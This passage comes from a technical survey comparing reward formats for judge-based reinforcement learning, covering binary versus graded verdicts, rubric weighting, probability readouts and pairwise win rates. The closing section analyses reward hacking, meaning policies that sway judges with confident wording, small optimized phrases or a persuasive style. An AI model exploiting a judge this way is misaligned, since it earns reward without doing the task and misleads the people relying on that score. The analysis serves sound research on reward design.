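The benefit came almost entirely from the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B. With that judge, verdict-then-critique beat critique-then-verdict in all eight comparisons, by an average of 0.018, even though it produced more tied pairs in all four training settings. With GPT-OSS-20B, the average difference was less than 0.001. With the 7B policy and judge, verdict-then-critique won three comparisons by less than 0.01 each and lost the fourth by 0.035.

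Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then follow it. If so, leaving the critique out should help as much as putting it after the verdict, since in neither case can it influence the verdict. But with Qwen2.5-3B, the verdict-only format never beat verdict-then-critique, and it beat critique-then-verdict in only four of eight comparisons. The rest of the benefit of verdict-then-critique must come from the instructions, such as telling the judge that it will have to justify its verdict, or from chance.

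### Many binary checks make a fine scale

True/False verdicts limit the reward to two values only if the rubric has a single criterion. With $K$ equally weighted criteria, the reward is the number of criteria met, which can take $K+1$ values. Unequal weights can produce many more. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) gives the upper limit as the product of the number of levels for each criterion. For binary criteria this is $2^K$, which the reward reaches only if every pattern of verdicts has a different total.

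One rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards* concerns how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. It has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall to avoid. Seven True/False verdicts form 128 patterns, and the weights determine how many different rewards those patterns produce:

| Weights for the seven criteria | Different rewards |
|---|---|
| All equal, with credit for avoiding the pitfall | 8 |
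| 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and −1, with negative totals set to 0 | 23 |
| 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for avoiding the pitfall | 34 |

Many combinations of met criteria still add up to the same total. With the last set of weights, meeting one essential criterion earns as much as meeting one important and one optional criterion, because 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0.

The number of possible rewards says little about ties if most responses get similar totals. Suppose that each response meets each of $K$ equally weighted criteria with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two responses then tie with probability

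$$P(\text{tie}) = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\binom{K}{k}p^k(1-p)^{K-k}\right]^2$$

| Criteria | Tied pairs, $p=0.5$ | Tied pairs, $p=0.9$ | Uniform groups of eight, $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 82% | 43% |
| 4 | 27% | 52% | 3.4% |
| 7 | 21% | 38% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 14% | 24% | 0.02% |

As rubrics get longer, uniform groups quickly become rare, but tied pairs decline slowly. A binary verdict therefore does the most harm when the rubric is short and the policy already does well. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani et al., 2026) dropped every training prompt with fewer than four criteria because short rubrics separated responses poorly.

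Responses to the same prompt tend to meet and miss the same criteria. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that 52% to 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every response in a group. If five of seven equally weighted criteria get the same verdict for every response, the other two allow only three different rewards.

A finer verdict scale can't separate responses that all fully satisfy every criterion, because an accurate judge would give each of them a 10 out of 10. The rubric needs harder criteria instead. According to *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), such responses account for nearly all the groups in its training runs where every response got the same reward (uniform groups). Extra criteria can also help when every response fails. *ARBOR* (2026) trained search agents on whether their final answers were correct.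 Adding rubric scores for the search itself produced different rewards within 32% to 42% of previously uniform groups, and the effect was largest where every answer was wrong.

Weights matter as well as length. Bhattarai and colleagues define an effective number of criteria:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

For the six positive weights in the bicarbonate rubric, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is 484/88, or 5.5. If one criterion had weight 10 and the other five had weight 1, it would be only 2.1. The verdict on the heavy criterion would then decide two-thirds of the reward, so partial credit would matter most there. If judge errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the variance they add to the reward is the variance of one criterion's error divided by $M_{\text{eff}}$. Errors shared across criteria don't average out.

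Yazdani and colleagues make the total finer without asking the judge for finer verdicts. They treat each criterion like an exam question, with a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$, which is how sharply the criterion separates good responses from poor ones. A response of quality $z_i$ meets the criterion with probability

$$P_{ij} = \Phi\big(a_j(z_i - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the quality that best explains all the verdicts together, with a mild pull toward an average value. Two responses that meet the same number of criteria can then get different rewards.

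This produced 2% to 58% fewer tied pairs than the usual weighted sum in all 12 combinations of policy and dataset. The average share of criteria met was 1.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.1 points higher for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.2 points lower for Qwen3.5-2B. Each condition was trained only once, so the smaller differences mean little. As in the True/False study, reducing ties did not reliably produce a better policy.

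Judging fewer criteria was more clearly harmful. When ordinary GRPO used a random half of each rubric, the share of criteria met fell by 2.3 points. Part of that drop may be unrelated to ties, because a response earns nothing for meeting a criterion that the judge skips.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* deliberately makes the reward coarser. It groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it, so that a policy can't collect easy points while missing the criterion that matters.

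### Separate checks or one overall score

*Rubrics as Rewards* trained Qwen2.5-7B with 16 responses per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It compared the explicit weighted sum with an implicit method, in which the judge gives each response one overall score from 1 to 10 against the whole rubric. For the bicarbonate question, the implicit method allows 10 different rewards and the explicit sum allows 34. The implicit method still did best overall, which the paper attributes to the brittleness of fixed weights.

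Ahmadi and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-14B on heart-related questions. Accuracy on 500 HealthBench questions rose from 0.362 for the starting model to 0.396 after training with separate checks and 0.412 after training with one overall score. The confidence intervals for the two trained models overlap almost completely. Two other formulas for combining separate binary checks reached 0.498 and 0.502, so a poor result from separate checks may reflect how they were combined.

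Ahmadi and colleagues attribute part of that gain to a bonus for long rubrics. But all the responses to a prompt share one rubric, and GRPO cancels any factor that multiplies their rewards equally, so the bonus can help only by changing the relative spacing of those rewards.

Giving the judge a rubric made a much larger difference than the choice of format did in any of these studies. *Rubrics as Rewards* reports that, on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, a policy trained on 1–10 scores reached 23.9% when the judge had no rubric, 31.7% when it had a reference answer instead, and 35.9% when it had a rubric. In a separate test, the rubric helped most with the smallest judge, Qwen-7B, raising the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7%. With a 14B judge, the gain was only 0.1 points.

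*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with several kinds of reward. It reports that a fine overall rating varied often enough to guide training but was noisy. Summed binary checks gave the best results on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam.

*CoRPO* (2025) found that a coarser scale trained a better policy. It compared whole-number scores from 0 to 10 with a four-value scale (−2, −1, 1 and 2). The coarser scale raised the average score over 16 attempts on familiar tasks from 0.37 to 0.56, but the score for succeeding at least once in 16 attempts fell from 0.85 to 0.83. The paper suggests that minor partial credits had weakened the training signal. However, the four-value scale has no neutral score, and its gap between −1 and 1 is twice as wide as its other gaps, so the comparison changed the spacing of the rewards as well as their number.

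### Win rates instead of scores

Pairwise win rates are also coarse, and they too can outperform a finer reward. In a group of eight responses, each response can win zero to seven comparisons, so its win rate has only eight possible values, while a pointwise reward model gives an almost continuous score. Wang, Li and colleagues compared the two while training the image generator FLUX.1-dev. They also tested a third reward that decided each comparison using the pointwise scores, which kept the order of the scores but discarded the size of the gaps between them. UniGenBench and GenEval both measure how well images match their prompts.

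| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| Pointwise scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates computed from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

On UniGenBench, converting the pointwise scores into win rates added 0.7 points, and switching to a pairwise judge added another 5.1. Wang, Li and colleagues call the change to relative rewards the key stabilizing factor. Their images support this, since the conversion to win rates greatly reduced the drift toward dark pictures. But most of the measured improvement came with the pairwise judge, which was also a different model, so the 5.1 points combine a change of model with a change of format.

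The method tolerated some errors. When the researchers reversed a random 10% of the comparisons, the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92, still well above the result for pointwise scores. They did not test errors that consistently favor one position.

Pairwise judging also took longer. For groups of eight, the time spent computing rewards rose from 3 to 7 seconds per training step. For groups of 16, which have 120 pairs, it rose from 5 to 22 seconds.

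## Do probability rewards train better policies than sampled verdicts?

Probability rewards have sometimes trained better policies than written verdicts from the same judge, but the gains are inconsistent, and most studies changed something else as well. A clean test would change only the rule that turns the judge's output into a reward, and keep the judge, prompt, answer format, data and training algorithm the same. It would also repeat each training run several times, because runs with identical settings can end with different scores. None of the studies below both isolates the rule and repeats the runs in this way.

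### One judge, two readouts

Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, came closest to answering this question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that have a reference answer. The judge saw the question, the last line of the policy's response and the reference answer, and decided without reasoning whether the two answers matched. Comparing two answers is easier than judging an open-ended response.

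The binary reward is the judge's verdict $c$, which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The soft reward uses the probability of the verdict that the judge wrote:

$$r = \begin{cases} p(1) & \text{if } c = 1 \\ 1 - p(0) & \text{if } c = 0 \end{cases}$$

If the judge puts all its probability on the two verdicts, both lines of the formula give the same number, and the soft reward is the probability of a match. If some probability falls on other tokens, the formula gives a higher reward when the judge writes "no match" than when it writes "match". For example, a judge that gives 0.72 to "match", 0.18 to "no match" and 0.10 to everything else produces a reward of 0.72 when it writes "match" and 0.82 when it writes "no match". The difference is negligible as long as other tokens receive little probability.

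Su and colleagues tested both readouts with every combination of two judges, three training algorithms and two question sets. The judges were Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and a 7B model fine-tuned on 160,000 examples labeled with the larger judge's verdicts. The algorithms were REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, and two variants, REINFORCE++ and RLOO. The mathematics questions came from Chinese schools, and the multi-subject questions came from college exams in fields such as medicine, law and economics. The table shows the percentage of test answers that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted as correct. The starting model scored 43.4 on mathematics and 15.0 on the multi-subject questions.

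| Algorithm | Judge | Math: binary | Math: soft | Multi-subject: binary | Multi-subject: soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 72B | 62.7 | 62.3 | 26.6 | **30.3** |
| REINFORCE | 7B | 62.5 | 62.2 | 27.3 | **31.2** |
| REINFORCE++ | 72B | 61.6 | 61.2 | **30.3** | 28.8 |
| REINFORCE++ | 7B | 62.0 | 61.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 |
| RLOO | 72B | 61.6 | 62.4 | 28.4 | **30.6** |
| RLOO | 7B | 63.0 | 62.9 | 28.1 | **30.0** |

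Soft and binary rewards performed almost equally well on mathematics. On the multi-subject questions, soft rewards added 1.9 to 3.9 points with REINFORCE and RLOO. With REINFORCE++, they added nothing under the smaller judge and lowered the score by 1.5 points under the larger one. The average gain across the six multi-subject comparisons is 1.7 points. A designer who tried every algorithm and judge and kept the best policy would get 30.3 with binary rewards and 31.2 with soft ones, so much of the apparent gain depends on the choice of algorithm.

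Su and colleagues suggest that the judge is nearly certain about most mathematics answers, so the two rewards are almost identical there. They suggest it is less certain in other subjects, where reference answers are more varied. The breakdown by field fits this explanation only loosely. With REINFORCE and the 7B judge, the soft reward added 7.2 points in the humanities, where wording varies most, but also 4.8 in the applied sciences and 3.7 in science and engineering. Within mathematics, REINFORCE with soft rewards did worse on elementary questions (by 1.9 points with the 72B judge and 0.9 with the 7B judge) and better on high-school questions (by 1.5 and 1.1), which have the longest reference answers. Each of those tests has 3,000 questions, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

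Switching from sampled verdicts to probabilities also changed the strength of the reward. Su and colleagues subtract the mean reward of the whole training batch and divide by the batch's standard deviation. Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.8 to half of a large batch and 0.2 to the other half. Sampled verdicts then have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the better responses get an average normalized reward of (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.6. The probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the soft reward for the same responses is 1.0. If the judge's probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the better responses would average 0.98 with sampled verdicts and 1.0 with soft rewards. When the judge is uncertain, soft rewards are therefore stronger on average than binary ones, relative to a fixed penalty for drifting from the starting model. Part of the multi-subject gain may come from that extra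 strength, which a designer could also get by lowering the penalty.

Scores also seem to vary between training runs by about as much as they differ between soft and binary rewards. In their main experiment, Su and colleagues trained policies on 30,000 examples using RLOO and the 7B judge. The policy trained with binary rewards scored 28.1 on the multi-subject questions, and the one trained with soft rewards scored 30.0. In a second experiment, which increased the amount of training data, the same binary setup scored 30.8 after 20,000 examples, higher than both earlier policies despite using less data. The two experiments drew different samples of questions and may have differed in other settings. With 100,000 examples, binary rewards reached 35.0, well above any soft result in the main experiment.

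The study also shows that a reward with more possible values can train a worse policy. Su and colleagues trained policies without a judge, using either an all-or-nothing rule that checks whether the reference answer appears in the response or a graded measure of how many words the two share. The graded measure did worse with every algorithm on both sets of questions. With REINFORCE, the policy trained on it scored 41.7 on mathematics, below the untrained model, while the policy trained on the rule scored 57.2. Word overlap penalizes a correct answer for extra words, so its finer distinctions mostly reflect something other than correctness.

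### Soft ratings from two judges

A larger gain appears in work with open-ended medical questions, but there the readout was one of several changes. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO. Two judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, each read the whole rubric and gave a response one overall rating without reasoning. The "hard" reward averages the two written ratings. The "soft" reward first computes each judge's expected rating $E_j$ and the variance of its rating distribution, $\text{Var}_j$, and then gives more weight to the judge with the narrower distribution:

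$$r = \frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{c_1E_1 + c_2E_2}{c_1+c_2} \qquad\qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1+\text{Var}_j}$$

Suppose one judge assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 to the ratings 3, 4 and 5, and a second judge assigns a probability of 1 to the rating 3. The first has an expected rating of 4.3, a variance of 0.41 and a weight of 0.71. The second has an expected rating of 3 and a weight of 1. The weighted average is 3.54, compared with 3.65 for a simple average, and dividing the weighted average by 5 gives a reward of 0.71.

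The researchers also filter out responses on which the judges' two ratings differ by more than 30% of the scale's range. Each of these responses receives the average reward of the rest of its group, so its advantage is zero. The table shows the policies' scores on the English part of HealthBench, where the untrained model scored 0.257.

| Source of the reward | Ratings | Disagreement filter | HealthBench |
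|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Written | No | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written | No | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Written | Yes | 0.342 |
| Both judges | Written | Yes | 0.295 |
| Both judges | Soft | No | 0.330 |
| Both judges | Soft | Yes | **0.364** |

With the filter in place, switching from written to soft ratings raised the score from 0.295 to 0.364. The switch changed at least three things. The reward came from expected ratings instead of written ones. The judges' weights depended on their confidence, whereas written ratings always get equal weights. The scale also appears to have changed, since the training settings list five points for soft ratings and ten for written ones.

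The two policies also trained on different selections of responses, because the filter applied the same threshold to expected ratings for one policy and to written ratings for the other. In the example above, the expected ratings differ by 1.3 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The threshold is 30% of the 4-point range, or 1.2, so the filter removes the response. If the same judges wrote their most probable ratings, 4 and 3, the gap would be 1 and the response would stay. On a ten-point scale, written ratings have to differ by at least 3 for the filter to remove a response.

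The written-rating result is also surprisingly low. It is more than 0.04 below what either judge achieved alone, and below the 0.342 that GPT-4o-mini achieved with the filter and written ratings from 1 to 5. The soft rewards lead that run by 0.022, rather than by 0.069. An unfiltered run that averaged written ratings from the same two judges would help explain the low score, but Liu and colleagues report such a run only for DeepSeek and Gemini. For that pair, adding the filter raised the score with written ratings from 0.307 to 0.347.

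Other results suggest that training runs vary a good deal. On half of the test prompts, the soft reward scored 0.331 without a filter, 0.235 with a threshold of 25%, 0.365 with 30% and 0.337 with 35%. For the DeepSeek and Gemini pair, on a sample of 1,000 prompts, removing 2% of responses lowered the score from 0.314 to 0.273, while removing 5% raised it to 0.330. It's hard to see why small changes to the filter would have such large and irregular effects. Liu and colleagues explain the results at the strict end by saying that the filter removes too much of the training signal, but chance differences between training runs would produce the same pattern. Their confidence intervals for HealthBench account only for the choice of test prompts.

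Changing the weighting formula had an even larger apparent effect. When the researchers kept the same expected ratings but replaced the variance-based weight with the probability of each judge's most likely rating, the score on the 1,000 prompts fell from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained model's 0.266. If these differences are real, the choice of weights matters more than the choice between soft and written ratings. But they may be mostly chance, in which case the gain of 0.069 from single runs could be too.

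Without the filter, soft ratings from both judges scored 0.330, slightly below either judge alone. One training example suggests why confidence weighting isn't enough. The rubric for an ethics question required the response to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should stand, and the response argued for overriding it. DeepSeek's expected rating was 1.96, while GPT-4o-mini's was 4.99. An average that close to 5 leaves almost no room for variance, so the formula gives GPT-4o-mini a weight of at least 0.96. Its probabilities contained no doubt that the reward could have used. (This example comes from an additional run with a newer DeepSeek model.)

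GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, which could favor policies it had trained. When GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regraded the answers, the filtered soft ensemble still ranked first with 0.355, while the policy trained by GPT-4o-mini alone fell from 0.339 to 0.308. The regrading left out the policy trained on written ratings from both judges, so it supports the ensemble's lead over single judges but not the comparison with written ratings. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with fixed answers, the researchers trained five policies per condition. The filtered soft ensemble averaged 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

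### Verdict probabilities in a self-judging loop

*SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain from probabilities, in a system that uses the judge's scores for several purposes. SERPO adapts a model to a set of prompts without reference answers or an outside judge. A frozen copy of the starting model writes a rubric for each prompt. Another frozen copy checks each response against each criterion, reasoning first and then answering True or False. The score is the verdict probability of True.

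As training proceeds, the system stores good, middling and bad responses to each prompt and uses them to revise the rubric. To choose which three responses to store, it looks for the trio with the largest value of

$$D = (r_1 - r_2)(r_2 - r_3)(r_1 - r_3)$$

where $r_1 \ge r_2 \ge r_3$ are their scores. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give $D = 0.3 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.12$. If the rubric had one criterion and the judge gave only True or False, the same responses would score 1, 1 and 0, and $D$ would be zero. If every trio in the group had a $D$ of zero, the system would store nothing.

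The ablation replaced the probabilities with hard verdicts. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on 500 HealthBench prompts, and GPT-5.1 graded its new answers to the same prompts. MedQA is a multiple-choice medical exam, and LLMEval-Med is a set of clinical questions that the policy had not trained on.

| Version | HealthBench | MedQA | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.3 | 53.8 | 59.8 |
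| SERPO with hard verdicts | 46.7 | 53.2 | 62.4 |
| SERPO with probabilities | **49.8** | **54.7** | **62.5** |

Replacing probabilities with hard verdicts lowered SERPO's HealthBench score by 3.1 points but kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over the starting model. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to ties, which remove score differences that GRPO needs. The experiment can't isolate that cause, because SERPO also uses the scores to choose the stored responses, decide which criteria survive and set their weights. Changing the readout therefore affects the rubric as well as the reward. A run that used hard verdicts only in the reward and kept probabilities for revising the rubric would separate the two effects.

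Hard verdicts lowered the HealthBench score less than any other ablation that still trained the policy. Freezing the rubric lowered it by 6.3 points, and freezing the stored responses lowered it by 5.9. The reported scores average three evaluations, which reduces the noise from generating and grading answers but doesn't measure how much the scores would change with a second training run.

The gain is also a little unexpected, because this judge reasons before its verdict. In the tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, and even more in Xu's, reasoning pushed verdict probabilities toward 0 or 1. If the same happens in SERPO, the two rewards are nearly identical for most criteria. The benefit must then come from the minority of criteria where the probability stays between those extremes, or from small differences that GRPO amplifies when it divides by the standard deviation.

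### Verdict probabilities against an answer key

Verdict probabilities can train a better policy, even without reference answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* shows this with two controls that the studies above lack: a random reward, which measures how much training improves the policy when the reward contains no information, and an exact answer key. Each run trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems for 100 steps with eight responses per problem, and only the reward changed between runs.

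Two of the rewards came from judges with 27 billion parameters or slightly fewer. Each judged whether the response's final answer was correct, without seeing the reference answer or writing any reasoning. The ordinary judge gave the probability of the option letter for "correct". The other, a *decision model*, used the same base model but was trained to give a probability for each option through a separate output. The researchers averaged each judge's probabilities over the two orders of the options and adjusted them with Platt scaling, fitted to 1,024 labeled answers.

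The table shows the percentage of problems solved. MATH500 has 500 problems, and the two AIME contests have 30 each. The last column gives the expected calibration error on the policy's own answers during training.

| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 72.2 | 11.3 | 9.4 | – |
| Random 0 or 1 | 72.8 | 12.3 | 8.5 | – |
| Ordinary judge, verdict probability | 75.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 | 0.141 |
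| Decision model, verdict probability | 76.8 | 16.5 | 10.8 | 0.074 |
| Answer key | 76.9 | 14.4 | 13.1 | – |

Training on the ordinary judge's probabilities raised MATH500 accuracy by 3.35 points (p = 0.0003), compared with 0.65 for the random reward. The decision model did as well as the answer key, which gives 0/1 rewards, so a coarse reward doesn't necessarily limit a policy's accuracy if its verdicts are right.

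These results don't establish which judge trains the better policy. The decision model's policy finished 1.3 points ahead of the ordinary judge's, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1 (p = 0.16), but halfway through training it was behind, 73.9 to 74.8. Two evaluations of the same checkpoint differed by almost a point, and each reward had only one training run.

This test also compared more than readouts, because the decision model's extra training had changed how it represents answers internally as well as how it reports them. When the researchers trained new readouts on each model's activations, using the same labels, the Brier score on sampled answers to a range of tasks was 0.198 for the ordinary model and 0.177 for the decision model, where lower is better.

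The decision model's calibration error was about half the ordinary judge's, but calibration error includes mistakes that don't affect training. On average, the ordinary judge's probabilities were 0.09 to 0.13 below the policy's true accuracy, and the decision model's were 0.04 to 0.06 below. A shortfall shared by all the responses to a problem would cancel out. But the ordinary judge mostly undervalued correct answers, which narrows the gap in reward between right and wrong answers and so weakens the update.

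Ranking answers within a group matters more directly. When only one of eight answers was correct, the decision model ranked it first 59% of the time and the ordinary judge 52% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random ranking. The decision model's advantage could affect only a minority of updates, because the eight answers were all correct or all wrong in 57% of groups.

No run used sampled verdicts, although the setup was well suited to testing them. The runs used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so verdicts sampled from each judge's final probability would give the same expected update as the probability itself. Any difference between the resulting policies would show the effect of sampling noise, including the random reward differences it creates in groups where every answer is right.

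### When the policy usually fails

The decision model was a weaker reward on hard problems. The researchers selected 1,758 problems that the starting model solved at most three times in eight attempts, and trained new policies on them for 50 steps. Because most answers would be wrong, they gave partial credit for correct steps. If $p$ is the judge's probability that the final answer is correct and $s$ is its estimate of the share of steps before the first error, the reward is

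$$r = p + (1-p)\cdot 0.5\,s$$

An answer with $p = 0.2$ and $s = 0.6$ earns 0.44. The policy trained this way reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 72.2% for the starting model and 75.3% for the policy trained with the answer key. The gain over the starting model is significant (p = 0.03), while the gap to the answer-key policy is not (p = 0.17). However, the policy trained this way also learned more slowly on the training problems.

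The researchers attribute the shortfall to overconfidence. The judge's average probability was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were correct. It had learned its calibration from a set with a much higher share of correct answers. The probabilities still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.89, but correct answers earned an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41. This gap of 0.32 is about a third of the gap of 1 under the answer key, and a smaller gap means a smaller update when rewards are not divided by their standard deviation.

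Overconfidence explains only part of that narrow margin. The judge's estimate of $s$ averaged about 0.5 on failed attempts, so a wrong answer would earn about 0.25 in partial credit even with $p = 0$. Partial credit alone did no visible harm, since a policy trained with it added to the answer key's reward scored 75.7%. The judge also narrowed the margin by giving more than a third of correct answers a probability below 0.5.

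The researchers propose recalibrating with about a hundred labeled answers to hard problems. Lowering all the probabilities would correct their average but might not widen the gap between right and wrong answers. There was no run on the hard problems with either the ordinary judge or sampled verdicts, so the result shows a limit of this judge and reward formula, not that probabilities are worse than written verdicts.

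### Agreement with people as indirect evidence

Some of the largest differences between readouts come from tests in which no policy was trained. *Uniworld-V2*, which presents an image-editing model, compares several readouts of one judge before choosing its reward. Annotators chose which of two edited images better followed the instruction, and the table shows how often each readout agreed with them.

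| Readout | Without reasoning | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled score | 60.8% | 62.4% |
| Probability of Yes | 67.0% | – |
| Expected score | **74.7%** | 63.4% |

All of these percentages match whole-number counts out of 194, which suggests that the test had about that many comparisons. Each figure would then have a standard error of 3 to 4 points. The expected score's lead over the sampled score is too large to be due to chance, but the differences among the other four readouts could be due to chance.

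Reasoning removed almost all of the expected score's advantage, which fits the narrowing of score distributions seen in other judges. The researchers' explanation is that a judge that writes an analysis attends more to its own text than to the image's details. If that were the only cause, reasoning should also have hurt the sampled score, but that score rose slightly.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the method's description gives a range of 1 to 5 for the sampled score and 0 to 5 for the expected score. Sampled scores are whole numbers, so they also tie often, and a tie can't match an annotator's preference for one image. Breaking those ties matters less for a reward under GRPO than for agreement with annotators.

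All the image-editing models were then trained on expected scores, so the study doesn't compare readouts in training. It does test a filter that drops a group of images if the group's mean reward is above 0.9 and its spread is below 0.05. With the instruction "change the car to red", for example, nearly every attempt succeeds, and the remaining differences in score are mostly noise. The filter raised the score on GEdit-Bench, a test of image editing, from 7.74 to 7.76, whereas replacing a 7B judge with a 32B one had raised it from 7.66 to 7.74. The filter may have had little to correct, because the paper's reward formula allows division by the standard deviation of all rewards instead of each group's own, and dividing by the overall figure would not magnify small differences within a group.

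In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit for agents that carry out computing tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash analyzed two attempts at a task and scored each on a 20-level scale, labeled with letters so that each score fits in one token. Written scores tied on 27% of comparisons. Using the probabilities of 20 score tokens instead of one raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 73.1% to 77.5%.

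Kwok and colleagues also trained policies on the expected score, but compared them with policies trained on sparse rewards, which carry much less feedback. The judge's reward made learning about 1.8 times as sample-efficient on simulated robot tasks, and about 1.1 times for Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. These results show that an expected score can add useful feedback to a task that has a success signal. They don't show that the probabilities were necessary, because there was no comparison with policies trained on the same judge's written scores.

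### The comparisons side by side

The pilot in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal*, described earlier, is the only comparison in the table that includes the logit difference, which did about as well as the probability. The RLBFF experiments used the logit difference throughout, so they can't show how it compares with the probability. The table also includes the probe reward that Xie and colleagues tested.

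In the table, "written" covers both sampled verdicts and the judge's most probable verdict, since several studies don't distinguish them in training.

| Study | Contrast | Result | What else differed or limits the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Written verdict or its probability, in 12 pairs of runs | Math: −0.7 to +0.8 points. Multi-subject: −1.5 to +3.9 | Strength of the normalized reward; one result per condition |
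| *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* | Thresholded verdict, probability, log-probability or logit difference | Gains of 7.3, 9.0, 13.3 and 9.3 points | One run per reward; standard errors of about 2 points |
| Liu and colleagues | Written or soft ratings from two judges, with a disagreement filter | HealthBench: 0.295 or 0.364 | Confidence weights, probably scale length, and which responses the filter removed |
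| Wang and colleagues | Hard verdicts or probabilities in SERPO | HealthBench: 46.7 or 49.8 | The scores also shape the rubric and choose stored responses |
| *Calibrated Decision Rewards* | Verdict probabilities from an ordinary judge or a decision model | MATH500: 75.5 or 76.8 (p = 0.16) | No written verdicts; the judges' internal representations differ |
| Xie and colleagues | Written verdict from an 8B judge or probe probability from a 1.7B judge | Rubric score: 0.594 or 0.643 | Judge size and access to GPT-4o's labels |
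| Kwok and colleagues | Sparse reward or expected score | About 1.8 times the sample efficiency on robot tasks, 1.1 times on math | No written scores from the same judge |
| *Uniworld-V2* | Sampled score, probability of Yes or expected score | Agreement with people: 60.8%, 67.0% or 74.7% | No training comparison; the score ranges may differ |

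## Which formats and readouts are easier to exploit?

Policies have exploited Yes/No verdicts, numeric scores and pairwise choices. A persuasive style sways pairwise verdicts more than ratings, but phrases optimized to fool a judge work better on ratings than on pairwise verdicts. The effect of the readout is unknown because no training study has changed only the readout and measured *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its reward without doing the task better.

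### Three routes to an unearned reward

*Threshold crossing* works on borderline responses. If a judge gives a response a P(Yes) of 0.45 and adding a confident closing sentence raises it to 0.55, the greedy verdict changes from No to Yes and the reward rises from 0 to 1. The response now earns as much as one that fully meets the criterion, so the policy gains nothing by doing the rest of the work or persuading the judge further.

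A policy can learn to exploit a graded reward, such as P(Yes) or the logit difference, in small steps. If a phrase raises P(Yes) from 0.10 to 0.12, a graded reward rises immediately, and the next phrase can build on that gain. The greedy verdict stays at No, so a reward based on it doesn't change. Sampling the verdict only makes the gain harder to detect, because the average still rises by 0.02. With a graded reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn that 0.02 into an advantage as large as one from a much bigger difference in reward.

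*Comparison bias* appears only when the judge sees two responses. Two equally accurate summaries might each get a 5 when the judge rates them alone, even if one sounds more confident. Side by side, the judge has little else to separate them, so tone can decide the winner, and a win rate counts a narrow win in full. (Slot bias also appears only in comparisons, but a policy can't choose its slot.)

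The table shows how much reward a policy gains from the same unearned shift in the judge's probability:

| Reward | P(Yes) from 0.45 to 0.55 | P(Yes) from 0.95 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy verdict | 1 | 0 |
| Sampled verdict, on average | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| P(Yes) | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Logit difference | 0.40 | 1.65 |

A greedy Yes/No verdict is likely to produce many responses that barely pass. The logit difference has no maximum, so it should keep rewarding more emphatic wording long after every response passes. A written 1–5 rating has four thresholds, each worth a quarter of the range, so crossing one raises the reward less than changing a No to a Yes. Using the expected score smooths those thresholds but lets a policy raise its reward in small steps. Pairwise rewards will probably depend on style most when responses are close in quality, as they often are when one policy wrote them all.

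### Style tips comparisons, optimized phrases inflate ratings

*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested four Llama and Qwen judges, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, for comparison bias. Each judge first assessed two responses to an MT-Bench question. A language model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions not to change its facts, and the judge assessed the pair again. Comparisons were scored by combining the probabilities of A, B and a tie over both orders of the responses, and ratings by the expected score on a 1–7 scale.

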